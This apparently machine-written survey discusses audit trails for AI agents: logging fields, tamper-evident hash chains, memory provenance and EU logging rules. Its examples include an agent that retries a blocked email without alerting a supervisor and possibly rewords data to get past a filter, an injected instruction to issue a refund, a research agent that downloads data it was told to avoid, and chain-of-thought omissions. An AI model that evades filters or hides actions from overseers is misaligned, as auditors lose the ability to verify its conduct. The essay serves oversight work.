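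Adding an approval field to the log does not help if the user has no chance to give approval. AgentDojo allows one user message per run, so the user cannot approve anything the agent later proposes. In τ-bench, a collection of simulated customer-service conversations, agents must ask before they change a booking or an order. Kekatos and colleagues found the customer's permission before the change in 1,039 of 1,980 runs.

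### The email case in numbers

Suppose the run that produced the leaked email consisted of ten relevant actions in seven phases. All details and figures in this example are invented.

| Phase | Relevant actions | In the log? |
|---|---|---|
| Assignment | Employee gives the agent the task | Yes |
| Research | Agent reads the customer's record, reads the order history and queries the outside service | Yes, all three |
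| Drafting | Agent saves a first draft | Yes |
| Blocked attempt | Agent tries to send the draft and a policy check stops it | No |
| Redrafting | Agent opens the draft again and saves a new version | Yes, both |
| Review | Employee responds to a request for approval | Yes, without the decision |
| Sending | Agent sends the email | Yes, without its approval status |

Every action needs five fields: what it was, who or what performed it, its input, its output and the time. The review and the sending also need a sixth, the approval decision, which the harness never stores. So seven of the nine entries are complete, and the other two have five of their six fields.

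An agent queried an outside service through a plug-in that the log does not record, so an auditor cannot fully trace who was responsible for that action. The log is an ordinary database table that any administrator can edit.

The company has four machine-checkable rules:

- An employee must approve any email containing customer data before the agent sends it.
- The agent may read only the records of the customer named in the task.
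- The agent may write to a customer only at the address in that customer's record.
- If a policy check blocks an email, the agent must alert a supervisor before trying again.

| Metric | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Action coverage rate | 9 ÷ 10 | 0.90 |
| Record fidelity | (7 × 1 + 2 × 5/6) ÷ 9 | 0.96 |
| Lifecycle phase coverage | 6 ÷ 7 | 0.86 |
| Gap burden | The blocked attempt | 1 step |
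| Structural policy decidability rate | 3 ÷ 4 | 0.75 |
| Attribution completeness | 8 ÷ 10 | 0.80 |
| Integrity strength | Editable table | Level 0 |

The auditor can learn from this log what the email contained, who received it and which records the agent had read. She can decide whether the agent followed the rules about customer records and addresses, and trace the email from the mail tool to the agent and then to the employee who assigned the task. She can also read the email to judge the recipient's complaint.

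She cannot decide whether the company kept its approval rule, because the log shows that the employee responded to the request but not whether the response was an approval or a refusal. She might inspect the harness to see whether it can send an email after a refusal, but that would be evidence of how the system should work, not of what happened that day. A record fidelity of 0.96 does not reveal the problem, because it is an average that counts the approval decision like any other field. If the company had twenty rules and she could decide all the others, the decidability rate would be 0.95 even though the approval rule was undecidable.

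The rule about blocked emails leads to a worse error. The agent broke the rule by making a second attempt without alerting anyone, but the log contains no blocked attempt, so software that checks it would report compliance. The decidability rate counts this as a success. An auditor who finds a field missing knows that she cannot answer, but if a whole event is missing, she may be confident in a wrong answer. Nian and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem. They note that their coverage metric cannot by itself distinguish a phase that never occurred from one that nobody recorded, and they suggest that systems may need to mark the start and end of each phase.

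The verdict also depends on whether the auditor can trust the table. If an administrator deleted an entry after the complaint, the auditor may have no way to tell.

### Whether there are exactly five conditions

Nian and colleagues argue that an audit needs all five conditions because each can fail while the others appear to hold. They also oppose adding a sixth. Policy checkability, for example, already covers timeliness through detection latency, while privacy limits how a company may collect evidence but is not part of auditability.

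Nian and colleagues arrive at five conditions because of how they divide the verdict. Their formal model treats the caller chain and the approval status as parts of an action's context, so one could merge responsibility into context and have four conditions, and the auditor would still need the same evidence. Their definition of auditability also requires a system to expose its evidence, but none of their metrics measures whether an auditor can obtain the record. They could fix this by calculating every metric only on the records the auditor receives.

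Record fidelity measures whether a field is present, and integrity strength measures protection against later changes, but neither measures whether the entry was accurate when the system wrote it. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Vispute and Kadam, 2026) describes an agent that reported a search in Montreal when its tool call named Ashburn. A signed log of the agent's reports would have preserved this mistake.

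One could extend "integrity" to include whether a record was accurate when written, but the scale from 0 to 3 would then need another measurement. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that they have not formally proved the five conditions complete and that future agents, such as robots, may require more. The conditions are a useful checklist of ways an audit can fail, but a system that meets all five may still have a false record.

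### Inferring what an action depended on

Most logs list an agent's steps in chronological order, which doesn't reliably show which steps depend on which. An agent may use a result twenty steps after receiving it, and two consecutive steps may be unrelated.

*AGENTTRAILS* (Wu, Castelo and colleagues, 2026) presents a prototype that infers the connections from an ordinary log. The program first looks for exact matches. If a database query returns a file called orders-4471.csv and a later tool call names that file, the program links the query to the later call. It then looks for weaker clues, such as a shared value or search term, and stores these as candidate links. A language model may propose corrections to the resulting graph, but the program rejects any that refer to nonexistent steps or have a result influence an earlier step. The three kinds of link stay distinguishable, so an auditor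 can rely only on exact matches.

In the email case, an exact match could show that the agent looked up the right order, but not where the phone number came from if the customer's record and the outside service had both returned it. That matters for responsibility because the company controls only one of those sources. Wu and colleagues annotated 234 dependencies by hand in ten runs to check their method. They call the preliminary results promising but report no accuracy figures.

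In *GRADE*, Zhao (2026) proposes grading each link by how the investigator knows about it. A link is observed if the log shows that two steps touched the same resource, declared if engineers added logging to capture it, and inferred if it rests on an assumption. An agent can read a file and ignore it, so even an observed link shows shared access and, as Zhao warns, "not proven reliance".

Zhao also tested whether such links help to predict which runs fail. In six collections of runs, he compared the recovered links with altered versions that connected each step to the same number of earlier steps, but often the wrong ones. He had predicted that the recovered links would predict failure better, but after correction for multiple tests they did not do so in any collection. The test was narrow, since two of the four measures he used could not change when he rewired the links. The result is still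 a good reason not to trust a dependency graph merely because it looks informative.

Recording dependencies during the run should work better than guessing them later. Shah and Kathrotia built a harness that records which earlier content went into each step, along with approvals and changes to memory. In 120 synthetic runs with planted faults, they identified the faulty step 98.3% of the time from the full records, compared with 16.7% from a log of tool calls. Without the records of where content came from, accuracy fell to 48.3%. They designed both the faults and the records meant to catch them, so results will probably be worse with real failures.

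An investigator can also test a dependency by experiment. Shah restarts an agent many times from a chosen step and counts how often the bad outcome recurs. In one of his examples, a customer's message contains a hidden instruction to issue a full refund. The step that issues the refund only carries out a decision made in the previous step, so blaming the last tool call would lead engineers to repair the wrong part. Shah looks for the latest step at which a fresh decision still makes a clear difference to the outcome. He validated the method on simulated runs with known answers and used mock tools, which avoids real side effects. An auditor would need the original model and the exact state of the run, so all the difficulties of replay apply here too.

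### Whether anyone can recover the agent's reasons

After the block, the agent in the email case wrote a new draft. It may have removed the sensitive data because the policy required it, or reworded the data so that the filter would not recognise it. The auditor can compare the drafts to see whether the data was removed or reworded, but if the new wording evaded the filter, she cannot tell from the agent's actions whether it intended this.

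Vispute and Kadam argue that an agent's reasons for its actions cannot in general be faithfully rebuilt from its saved state. Their example is an agent that diagnoses database failures. It might check a connection service because it is working through the system layer by layer, or because it noticed a code in an error message. The tool calls and results are identical in both cases. The model may not have stated its reason, and if it did, the statement may be a justification invented afterwards. It is also uncertain what the agent concluded from each result and how that changed its plan.

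They accept that investigators can sometimes extract reasons from the model's stored text, but object mainly that the results are unreliable and hard to compare across thousands of runs. They therefore want the agent to record what it intends, observes and infers in three separate fields at every step.

This gives an auditor consistent records made at the time of the action, but the agent still writes them about itself. Vispute and Kadam acknowledge that the agent may rationalise or produce plausible filler. Their partial remedy is separate software that intercepts tool calls and compares them with the agent's account. This software would catch the false report about Montreal but cannot check a stated motive. They have not yet published a full evaluation.

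Many models also write a chain of thought, which is text produced while working towards an answer, but this text can omit things that influenced the answer. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) tested for such omissions by adding hints to multiple-choice questions. When the models changed their answers to follow a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its chain of thought 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. An auditor therefore cannot conclude that something had no influence just because the chain of thought omits it.

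The models were older and the hints fairly easy. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) found that models were much more likely to reveal their use of a clue when the clue took several steps to work out. A model that needs to write down intermediate results has less opportunity to leave them out. This is encouraging for audits of long, difficult tasks, though a model may decide to include a phone number in an email without any written reasoning.

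Researchers still disagree about how to interpret such tests. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) argues that the results depend on the classifier used to judge the text, so an auditor should not treat any single percentage as a fixed error rate. *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) makes the more radical claim that a model's reasoning happens in its internal computation and not in what it writes.

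A chain of thought is still worth keeping because it records what the model wrote before it acted. If the agent in the email case wrote that it would disguise an account number to get past the filter and then did so, the auditor would have strong evidence of evasion. She would learn very little if it wrote only that it wanted to be helpful, since a model could write that before almost any action. She should compare either statement with the drafts and tool calls.

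For most rules, an auditor does not need to know why an agent acted. An agent that sends customer data without approval, for example, breaks the company's rule whatever it was trying to do. Companies can make their agents easier to audit by writing rules about conduct that can be logged, and by using evidence about reasons mainly to decide what to repair.

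## What an audit trail has to record

The fields that an agent's audit trail needs fall into eight groups, each of which answers a different kind of question for an auditor.

### What each group of fields is for

Every entry should identify the agent that acted, the person or agent that gave it the task, and the permission it used. If the log attributes an email only to an employee's account, the auditor cannot tell whether the employee or the agent sent it. Attribution is harder when agents delegate to other agents. *Springdrift* (Brady, 2026) describes a fault in a system where a main agent hands work to subordinate agents. One tool passed text from a subordinate agent to the main agent as if the human operator had typed it, and the system's monitoring treated the text as normal user input. An auditor relying on those records could have blamed the operator for instructions that came from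 software.

The second group consists of the versions of everything that shaped the action: the model, the prompt, the tools, the harness and the permissions. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) gives the example of a bank whose chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage. Months later, the bank's investigators need to know which model was serving customers that day, which prompt template and settings were active, and whether anyone had made an emergency fix. In many companies, this information is scattered across tracking tools, configuration files and email threads. Without it, an auditor cannot tell whether a fault belongs to the current system or to one the company has already replaced. Tools need version numbers too, because a supplier can change what a tool does without changing its name. The trail also has to record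 the permissions in force at the time of the action, since somebody may have widened them afterwards.

The trail also has to include what the agent read. *ContextNest* (Sulpovar, Konsynski et al., 2026) describes a purchasing agent that approves a vendor under a risk limit the company had replaced a year earlier. The search system had returned an archived copy of the policy, and no record showed which version the agent used. Storing the search query would not have been enough, because the same query can return different documents. Sulpovar and colleagues ran 50 queries 20 times each on a common kind of search index, which looks for passages with a similar meaning, and 40 of the queries did not always return the same documents. The rate may be lower elsewhere, since they chose settings that encourage such variation and rebuilt the index between repetitions, but an auditor still needs the identity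 and version of each document that the search returned.

For each tool call, the harness should store the tool's name, the full arguments and the result. Without the arguments, an auditor may see that the agent queried the customer database but not whose record it opened. She also needs the result to distinguish an agent that misread correct data from one that received wrong data. The harness should copy the arguments and result directly from the call, because an agent's summary of what it did can be wrong.

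The log entry for an approval needs the approver's name, the decision, the time and a reference to the exact content approved. If the agent could edit a draft after approval, an entry that says only "approved" might cover text that the approver never saw. Refusals and blocked attempts need their own entries, or the auditor will see only the attempt that succeeded. Retries and fallbacks need entries too. A harness may switch to a second model when the first does not respond, and an auditor who does not know about the switch will examine the wrong model. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz et al., 2026) lists ways for a human to override an agent among the requirements for accountability, so the log should record when someone overrides the agent.

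If the agent has a memory, the trail must show which stored notes it read before acting and what it stored afterwards. Otherwise an auditor may find an action with no visible cause in the run.

The reported result of a tool call does not prove what happened outside the company. A mail server can accept a message and fail to deliver it, and a payment can go through even though the request appeared to time out. The harness should keep any reference number that the outside system returns. With a payment reference, an auditor can check the bank's records to see whether a customer received a refund once, twice or never.

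Finally, each entry needs its own identifier, a start and end time, and links to the events that led to it. Times alone are an unreliable guide to the order of events when several computers contribute to the log, because their clocks may differ by a few seconds. An approval could then appear to come after the email it allowed, but a link from the email to the approval would preserve the correct order.

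### A sample entry

This entry records the agent in the email case sending its message. All the details are invented, and the event numbers follow the ten actions of the earlier example.

| Field | Recorded value |
|---|---|
| Event | Event 10 of run 52: send email |
| Time | 12 March, 14:11:07 to 14:11:09 |
| Actor | Mail agent, on a task from employee 31 (event 1) |
| Permission | Send as employee 31; valid from 2 March to 30 June |
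| Versions | Model 4.2, prompt 31, mail tool 2.0, harness 118, email policy 7 |
| Material read | Customer's record (event 2), order history (event 3), outside service (event 4), memory M-207 |
| Input | Recipient's address; draft 2 (event 8) |
| Approval | Employee 31 approved draft 2 at 14:10:42 (event 9) |
| Earlier attempt | Policy check blocked draft 1 (event 6) |
| Result | Mail server accepted the message as number 88213 |
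| Memory written | None |

The entry refers to other records instead of copying them, so the trail has to store each draft only once. An auditor can follow the references to confirm that the employee approved the same draft that the agent sent. She can also look up message 88213 in the mail server's own log. The list of material shows what the agent had read, but not whether it relied on each item.

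Most of these references point to other events in the same run. But memory M-207 is older than the run, and an ordinary run log may not record where the memory came from.

### Memories older than the run

Suppose M-207 is a note that the customer wants full account details in every email. The agent stored it on 12 August, seven months before the leak, while running on an older model. A good log of the March run would record the note's contents and the fact that the agent read it. It would not record whether the customer had asked for this, the older model had inferred it from a single conversation, or an attacker had planted it in a web page the agent read. Responsibility for the leak could depend on which of these happened.

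*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on agents whose behaviour depends on information kept from earlier tasks. An agent that runs only once a day counts as "always-on" if it keeps a memory between runs. The survey codes 435 works by the stages of the memory lifecycle they deal with. Of these, 269 cover retrieval and 200 cover writing to memory, but only 88 cover audit and 27 cover rollback, which here means undoing decisions that rested on bad information.

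Ding and colleagues describe their collection as a map of what they searched, not a census. They looked especially hard for work on topics such as rollback and deletion, which should make these topics look more common than they are. Some of the coding required judgement, but a second coder working blind on 236 of the works mostly agreed about the stages (pooled agreement 0.82). The counts cover research literature, so they may miss audit tools that companies built but never wrote about.

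In the same survey, Ding and colleagues model a memory as a record with eight parts:

- the content
- the authority that allows it to influence actions
- its scope, such as one customer or one task
- whether and how it may change
- its provenance, meaning its sources and any changes made to them
- links to the decisions it has influenced
- its type: evidence, preference, policy, skill or commitment
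- the time

They find that most memory systems explicitly represent only the content. The other parts would help the company investigate M-207. Its provenance would identify the conversation or web page the note came from. Its type would show whether the agent had stored a fact about one past request or a standing instruction, and its links would lead the company to any other emails it had affected.

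The survey's main argument about audit is that a system has to store this lineage when it writes the memory, because later processing can destroy it. Agents often condense old notes into summaries to save space. If a program merges M-207 with three other notes and drops their sources, an auditor can read the resulting sentence but cannot tell which note contributed the part about account details. The program therefore has to record sources at the first write and keep them through every merge. Ding and colleagues base this on how such systems work, not on an experiment, but their reasoning is sound. If the company still had its old run logs, an auditor might sometimes recover a lost source by searching them for similar wording, but she would have only a plausible match, not proof.

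An audit cannot rely on users to recall what the record leaves out. Ding and colleagues cite an audit of 2,050 memory entries from real use, 96% of which the system had created silently, without the user's authorisation. They also compared the public documentation of several commercial assistants. Users of ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot, for example, can inspect and delete saved memories, but the documented controls rarely show which earlier memories a stored note came from or what permissions applied when the assistant stored it. Ding and colleagues did not test what the companies record internally.

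### Two working designs

Brady built Springdrift to run an agent continuously while keeping enough records to reconstruct its decisions. The agent's memory consists of ten stores, including facts, tasks, past cases and emails. In normal operation, the software only adds entries to these stores. It works out the current state by replaying the entries in order, so an investigator can trace any fact to the step that created it. A separate log links each model call, tool call, safety decision and delegation in a tree that starts from the original request. The software also saves regular copies in git, which keeps earlier versions of files.

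Brady demonstrates the log on one 56-second episode from 28 March 2026. The records show that the request passed the input checks, that the software sent it to a particular model, and that the agent made six model calls and five tool calls before it replied. Brady could reconstruct this without access to the running system.

Springdrift also shows why an audit trail may need to record more than the content of a memory. The software gives each fact a confidence score that halves every 30 days by default, so a score of 0.8 falls to 0.2 after 60 days. To know how much weight the agent gave a fact in March, an auditor needs the fact, the date the agent read it, and the half-life setting at that time.

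The evidence comes from one installation with one operator, who used it on 19 of 23 days. Brady chose the reported episodes as illustrations and did not rigorously check whether the agent diagnosed its own faults correctly. The stores only grow, and nobody has tested how the design performs over a long period. The 23-day trial is too short to show whether an auditor could trace a memory like M-207 after seven months.

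ContextNest deals with the documents an agent reads. A reviewer approves each document for agents to use, and the software keeps earlier versions of it. Whenever somebody publishes a document, the software stores a checkpoint, which lists the current version of every published document. When an agent reads a document, the log entry contains the document's address, version and author, the time of its last edit, the current checkpoint and the time of access. An auditor can use the checkpoint to rebuild the whole library as it stood when the agent read the document.

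Sulpovar and colleagues tested the design with 30 questions whose answers differed between current and archived documents. A model answered 97% correctly when the software selected current documents for it by type and topic. It scored 93% with a keyword search that also covered the archive, but only 90% with a keyword search of current documents alone, so old versions cannot explain most of the software's advantage. These gaps amount to one or two questions, and one author runs the company that develops ContextNest. The test does include a clear example of the danger, in which the model confidently gave an obsolete answer from an archived standard.

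Data from live services is harder to preserve because it may have changed by the time of an audit. ContextNest can store a full copy of each result, but by default it deletes the copy after 30 days unless a reviewer keeps it. Sulpovar and colleagues describe an auditor recovering such a copy six months later. This would work only if the company had set a longer retention period or saved the copy before it was deleted. After deletion, the auditor could confirm that a result had existed but could not read it.

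The ContextNest paper states that its system does not control which actions an agent may take or prove which agent read a document. The system can reveal many later changes to the history but cannot prevent them. The company with the email agent would therefore need something like Springdrift's log of actions as well as ContextNest's record of documents.

### Technical standards

Companies can take some of these fields from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that defines common formats for monitoring software so that one company's tools can read another's data. Its conventions for generative AI give standard names to fields such as the model, the agent, the tool and the amount of text processed, and they link each operation to the one that started it. This covers much of what an engineer needs to find a slow or failed step. In 2025, the conventions made recording the text of prompts and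 answers optional, because it may be sensitive, and had no standard fields for a human approval or the origin of a memory. A company could therefore follow them and still be unable to tell whether the agent kept its approval rule.

*PROV-AGENT* (2025), from a team that includes researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, is better suited to tracing where information came from. It extends PROV, a general web standard for linking data to the activities that produced it and the people or programs responsible. It adds an agent's prompts, responses and decisions, and links them to the rest of a workflow and its results. The team built it for scientific work and evaluated it on systems spread across several facilities. In the email case, such links could show which source supplied a phone number, if the harness captured them at the time. But PROV has no built-in term for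 an approval or a refusal, so a company would have to define its own, and the standard does not set how long to keep the data.

Ojewale and colleagues propose an audit trail that follows a model, rather than an individual run, from its training data through testing and release to monitoring in use. The trail records people's decisions as separate events, including waivers that allow a project to skip a requirement. They also provide a small software library for recording these events. In one of their examples, a clinic uses software to draft notes for doctors, and some patients then receive late follow-up care. Investigators would need to know which version was in use, who approved its wider release, and how often doctors accepted its drafts with hardly any changes.

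This kind of trail can show that a company approved an agent for sending email and under what conditions, but it was not designed to show whether an employee approved the message of 12 March. The two records are most useful together. If "model 4.2" in the sample entry links to the release decision for that version, an auditor can trace a bad email to the tests and waivers for that model.

Both kinds of record become harder to keep when agents from several companies work together. If each company logs its own part correctly but uses different identifiers, nobody can connect the parts. The company that runs the software coordinating the agents is in the best position to assign shared identifiers, but contracts would have to give it the right to collect the records.

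### Logging duties in the EU

Three articles of the EU AI Act deal with logs, and all apply only to high-risk systems. Article 12 requires such a system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs are meant to help identify risks and major modifications, help the provider monitor the system after sale, and help the company using it monitor its operation. The article sets minimum contents only for certain systems that identify people remotely by biometric data. Those logs must include details such as the times of each use and the people who checked the result.

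Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other EU or national law sets a different period. Article 26 places a similar duty on the companies that use the system. Both duties, like the Act's other duties for high-risk systems, begin in December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the kind of system.

The Act therefore leaves the choice of fields open for most agents. It does not expressly require an entry for each tool call, the text that an employee approved, or the source of a memory. Providers could reasonably disagree about whether they need all of these to meet the purposes in Article 12. An international standard on AI system logging, ISO/IEC 24970, reached the draft stage in 2025 and may supply some of the missing detail.

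Six months is also a short time to keep logs for an agent with a memory. If the email agent were a high-risk system, the company could have deleted the log of 12 August in the middle of February. In March, the agent could still have acted on M-207, but the evidence of where it came from would have been gone. The email agent is unlikely to count as high-risk, so the company would probably have no duty under these articles to keep a log at all.

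### Privacy, secrets and storage

A complete audit trail contains copies of the information that the company is trying to protect. In the email case, it would include the customer's record, both drafts and the message that disclosed too much. Anyone who broke into the log could leak all of it. EU data-protection law also bars companies from keeping personal data longer than they need it, and often gives people a right to have it deleted.

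Deletion is particularly awkward for stores that accept only additions. Ding and colleagues note that such a store makes it easier to see what happened, but that it may be impossible to honour a deletion request without breaking the additions-only rule. Even if the original entry is removed, its content may survive in summaries, search indexes and saved prompts. To find those copies, the company needs to know which records came from which others, the same lineage that an auditor needs to trace a memory.

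The harness can reduce the conflict by replacing each sensitive value with a code before storing it, and using the same code for that value throughout the log. The auditor can then see that an account number in the customer's record also appeared in the agent's draft email, without seeing the number itself. If the harness left a blank instead, she couldn't tell whether the agent had put the number in the email. The company should generate the codes with a secret key, because otherwise an outsider could calculate the code for every possible phone number and look for a match. The auditor still needs the original message to judge a complaint about what an email disclosed.

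The company can also keep the full content and restrict who sees it. Engineers could use event types, times and version numbers for everyday repairs, while only named investigators could open the text of a message, and only after a complaint. The system should log each time they do so. Restricting access also protects trade secrets. A developer that does not want to publish its prompt can give customers a version number and let an auditor read the prompt at the developer's premises, as Illinois will allow for sensitive material from 2028. The log should never contain passwords or access keys, because no audit question requires them. It only needs to identify which key the agent used.

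Retention periods can vary by field. A company might delete the text of routine emails after a year and keep the times, versions and approvals for several years, since these contain much less personal information. It needs a way to suspend deletion as soon as somebody complains. If an agent keeps notes in memory, the company should keep a record of each note's origin for as long as the agent can read the note, and then until nobody is likely to challenge an action that relied on it.

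Storage may be less of an obstacle than it seems, at least for agents that work mainly with text. Springdrift's stores took up 41.3 megabytes over 23 days. At that rate, one agent would need about 655 megabytes a year, and a thousand agents about 655 gigabytes, which would fit on an ordinary hard drive. An agent that processes video or a service that handles millions of requests would need far more. Companies can limit growth by storing each document version once and referring to it from each entry that uses it, as in the sample above. Protecting the records and answering deletion requests will probably cost most companies more than storage.

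## Altered, missing and incomplete records

An auditor can rely on a log only if she has reason to believe nobody changed it after the harness wrote it. Engineers can protect a log in several ways, each of which exposes some changes but not others.

### Protecting a log of three entries

Suppose that, in a different version of the email case, the employee refused the draft and the agent sent it anyway. The log has three entries:

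1. 14:02: policy check blocks draft 1.
2. 14:10: employee 31 refuses draft 2.
3. 14:11: agent sends draft 2.

Suppose an administrator wants to hide the fault by changing "refuses" to "approves". In an ordinary database table, he can edit the word without leaving a trace. This is level 0 on the integrity scale that Nian and colleagues use.

At level 1, the log is append-only, meaning the logging software accepts new entries but will not delete or reorder old ones. This prevents the easiest form of tampering, but the log contains nothing that would show whether entry 2 still has its original wording. If the administrator can reach the stored files without going through the logging software, he can still change the word.

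Level 2 adds a hash chain. A hash function turns any text into a short string of characters, which works as a fingerprint. The same text always gives the same fingerprint, a change of one letter gives a different one, and nobody has a practical way to find a second text with the same fingerprint. If H is the hash function, the software calculates:

- F1 = H(entry 1)
- F2 = H(entry 2 and F1)
- F3 = H(entry 3 and F2)

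The log stores each entry's fingerprint, a hash, beside the entry. If the administrator edits entry 2, the auditor can recalculate its fingerprint, F2, and see that the stored one no longer matches. If the administrator replaces F2 as well, F3 no longer matches, because it was calculated partly from the original F2. But anyone can calculate a hash, so the administrator can also replace F3 and any later fingerprints, and the altered log will then pass every check.

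At level 3, the logging system signs the fingerprints with a secret key. Anyone can use the matching public key to check a signature without relying on the company's software. The administrator can still calculate a new F2, but he cannot sign it without the secret key, so the company has to prevent him from accessing that key.

Signatures don't prevent two kinds of tampering. The administrator can delete entry 3 together with its signature, and the first two entries still form a valid signed log with no record that the agent sent the email. The company also holds the secret key, so it could rewrite the whole log and sign it again.

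An outside party can close both gaps by holding a copy of the latest fingerprint. The company might send one to its auditor every hour. Each fingerprint depends on all the entries before it, so F3 alone is enough to check the whole log. If the company later deletes or rewrites anything, the log will no longer produce the F3 that the auditor holds. She will know that something changed, but to find out what, she would need a full copy of the log, which brings privacy problems. Whoever holds the key can also still change entries written since the last hourly deposit.

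The table shows which changes an auditor could detect, assuming that the company deposited F3 before anyone changed the log.

| What happens | Hash chain | Signed hash chain | Signed chain and outside fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Administrator edits entry 2 only | Detectable | Detectable | Detectable |
| Administrator edits entry 2 and recalculates the fingerprints | Not detectable | Detectable | Detectable |
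| Administrator deletes entry 3 | Not detectable | Not detectable | Detectable |
| Company rewrites the log and signs it again | Not detectable | Not detectable | Detectable |
| Harness never records the refusal | Not detectable | Not detectable | Not detectable |

In the last row, the log has only ever had two entries. Its fingerprints match, its signatures are genuine and it agrees with the auditor's copy. The auditor can find the gap only by comparing the log with something else, such as the employee's own copy of the refusal.

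Nian and colleagues point out that a signature covers only the period after signing, so a company also cannot add the protection afterwards. If it signs its March log in April, the auditor learns only that nobody has changed the log since April.

### How common and how expensive protection is

Only two of the research systems and frameworks that Nian and colleagues compared had any form of tamper-evident record. One was Ojewale and colleagues' library for recording a model's history.

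Nian and colleagues also looked for signs of poor auditability in six open-source projects. They used Agent Audit, a program that searches an agent's code and settings for known kinds of security weakness without running the agent. It reported 617 findings and rated 269 of them critical. About 64% of the findings concerned tools that accept input from the model without checking it. Nian and colleagues argue that such a tool cannot produce trustworthy records of its actions.

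The scan is only indirect evidence, as they acknowledge. An agent's security does not show how good its logs are, or whether it keeps any. *DEMM-Bench* (2026), a benchmark that scores the evidence behind individual agent decisions, likewise treats the 617 findings as a measure of project security. The raw count may also exaggerate the problem, since only 134 findings were in the program's highest confidence tier. When Nian and colleagues scanned a seventh project, the personal assistant OpenClaw, with a later version of the program, the program classed 615 of 680 findings as likely false positives. Most of those reflected permissions that OpenClaw deliberately gives its extensions.

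A program called Aegis intercepts each tool call before it runs, checks it against the company's rules, and allows it, blocks it or holds it for a human. It records the call and the decision in a signed hash chain, which is level 3. In a test of 1,000 consecutive calls, the median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, and the delay was no more than about 23 milliseconds for 99% of calls. At the median delay, an agent that makes 100 tool calls would lose less than a second in total, while a model usually takes between one and 30 seconds to respond.

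Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in a test set and wrongly stopped 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. The attacks were hand-picked, so it may do worse against attackers who adapt. Nian and colleagues do not separate the time spent signing from the time spent checking, and waiting for a human's approval would add to the delay. Aegis is also more reliable at identifying the program that made a call than the chain of agents and people behind it. Even so, the delay seems a poor reason to leave an agent's log unsigned.

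### Attributing text when the logs are gone

An agent's output often circulates without its log. If several agents write parts of a report and someone pastes it into an email, the text no longer shows which agent wrote what. Nian and colleagues describe a partial remedy called implicit execution tracing. When a language model chooses its next word, several words are often almost equally suitable. The tracing software uses a secret key to make some of them slightly more likely, which leaves a statistical pattern in the text. An auditor with the register of keys can later search the text for these patterns and for the points where one pattern changes to another.

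In tests with teams of four to six agents, the method attributed 82% to 87% of the text correctly. It also recovered most of the order of the agents' passages, but not which agents had communicated. After the experimenters removed every agent identifier, the method's attribution score fell to between 21.5% and 24.5%, while the other methods they tried scored between 0% and 4.2%. These results are hard to compare with the earlier ones because the second test probably used a stricter measure. The other methods scored far below the 17% to 25% expected from random guessing among four to six agents.

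A result near 20% might give an investigator a lead, but it is far too weak to assign blame. The method also has to be running when the agents write, so it cannot help a company that had not set it up beforehand. In the email case, it might show which agent wrote the sentence with the account number, but not whether an employee approved the message. The tests also did not include an attacker who tried to destroy the pattern.

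Nian and colleagues built all three tools themselves and say that independent replication would strengthen their case. The overhead figure should be the easiest to replicate, because other engineers can time the same process on their own agents.

### Finding false claims in an intact record

Even when a log is complete and genuine, an auditor has to find the relevant part. *DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem with an AI system that carries out scientific research. The system saves each question it investigates, the resulting report and a copy of any code. Separate AI programs, called audit agents, can search these records and repeat the analyses.

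Queen and colleagues took 50 claims that the system had made at the end of a project on classifying stars, altered 25 of them to make the results look better, and asked an audit agent to find the false ones. They repeated this with five different selections of claims. They scored the agent using F1, which combines the share of false claims it finds with the share of its accusations that are correct. A perfect score is 1. The agent averaged 0.965 with the full records and 0.268 with only the report. Calling every claim false would have scored 0.67, so without the records the agent must have missed most of the altered claims.

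How the records were organised also mattered. Auditors did worse on two other AI systems, one that kept its evidence in separate notebooks and one that kept it in a single large folder. In one report, Queen and colleagues had raised a figure for data coverage from 44.3% to 58.7%. Only three of six auditors noticed, because the summary they read only pointed to another file with the true number. All three auditors of another report missed the removal of a warning about how the system had tested its model. The evidence was still there, but it was scattered across several experiments.

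Human reviewers also did better with help. Queen and colleagues gave eight people a research paper containing deliberate errors and an hour to find them. Four had only the paper and the code, while the other four also had the saved records and an audit agent. In the group with audit agents, 14 of 33 reported findings matched a planted error, compared with 1 of 21 in the other group. The difference is large, but four people per group is a tiny sample. Because the same group had both the fuller records and the AI assistant, it is also unclear which of them helped.

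In both experiments, the reports were false but the records were accurate. If the record were false too, an audit agent that compared the claim with it would confirm the claim. But an audit agent also found a genuine fault during the project. It discovered that the research system had downloaded test data it had instructions to avoid, and identified the round of work in which this happened.

### Before, during and after a run

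Using a record to work out what went wrong is harder than using it to check a particular claim. *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 72 methods could audit agents when given different amounts of evidence. Three of the researchers also worked on *Auditable Agents*.

Before a run, an auditor has only the agent's configuration, from which the methods had to identify permissions that the agent did not need for its task. Flagging every permission gave an F1 score of 0.60, compared with 0.65 for a set of written rules and 0.70 for a language model, so the gains were small. The test was also flawed in one of the six collections of configurations, where the necessary permission always came first. A rule that flagged everything after it got a perfect score on that collection without using any of the permissions' names. Zhao and colleagues found this flaw themselves and report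 each collection separately.

During a run, the methods had to predict whether the agent would fail. Each method's score is the chance that it ranks a failed run as riskier than a successful one, so guessing scores 0.5. On software repair tasks, one method that used the links between steps scored 0.74 after a quarter of the run. But a method that used only the size of the record so far scored 0.79, because failed runs in this collection tended to be shorter. A company watching a live agent could not use the record's size this way, since it would not know when a quarter of the run had passed. On simulated customer-service tasks, no method reached 0.70 even with the complete record.

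Zhao and colleagues tested whether methods could name the step at which a run went wrong, using 126 failed runs in which people had already marked the decisive mistake. The best language model in the main comparison, GPT-5.5, named the right step 45% of the time, compared with 12% for random choice. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, which were tested separately, scored between 45% and 50%. The models saw at most 1,500 characters of each step, so some of their errors may be due to missing text.

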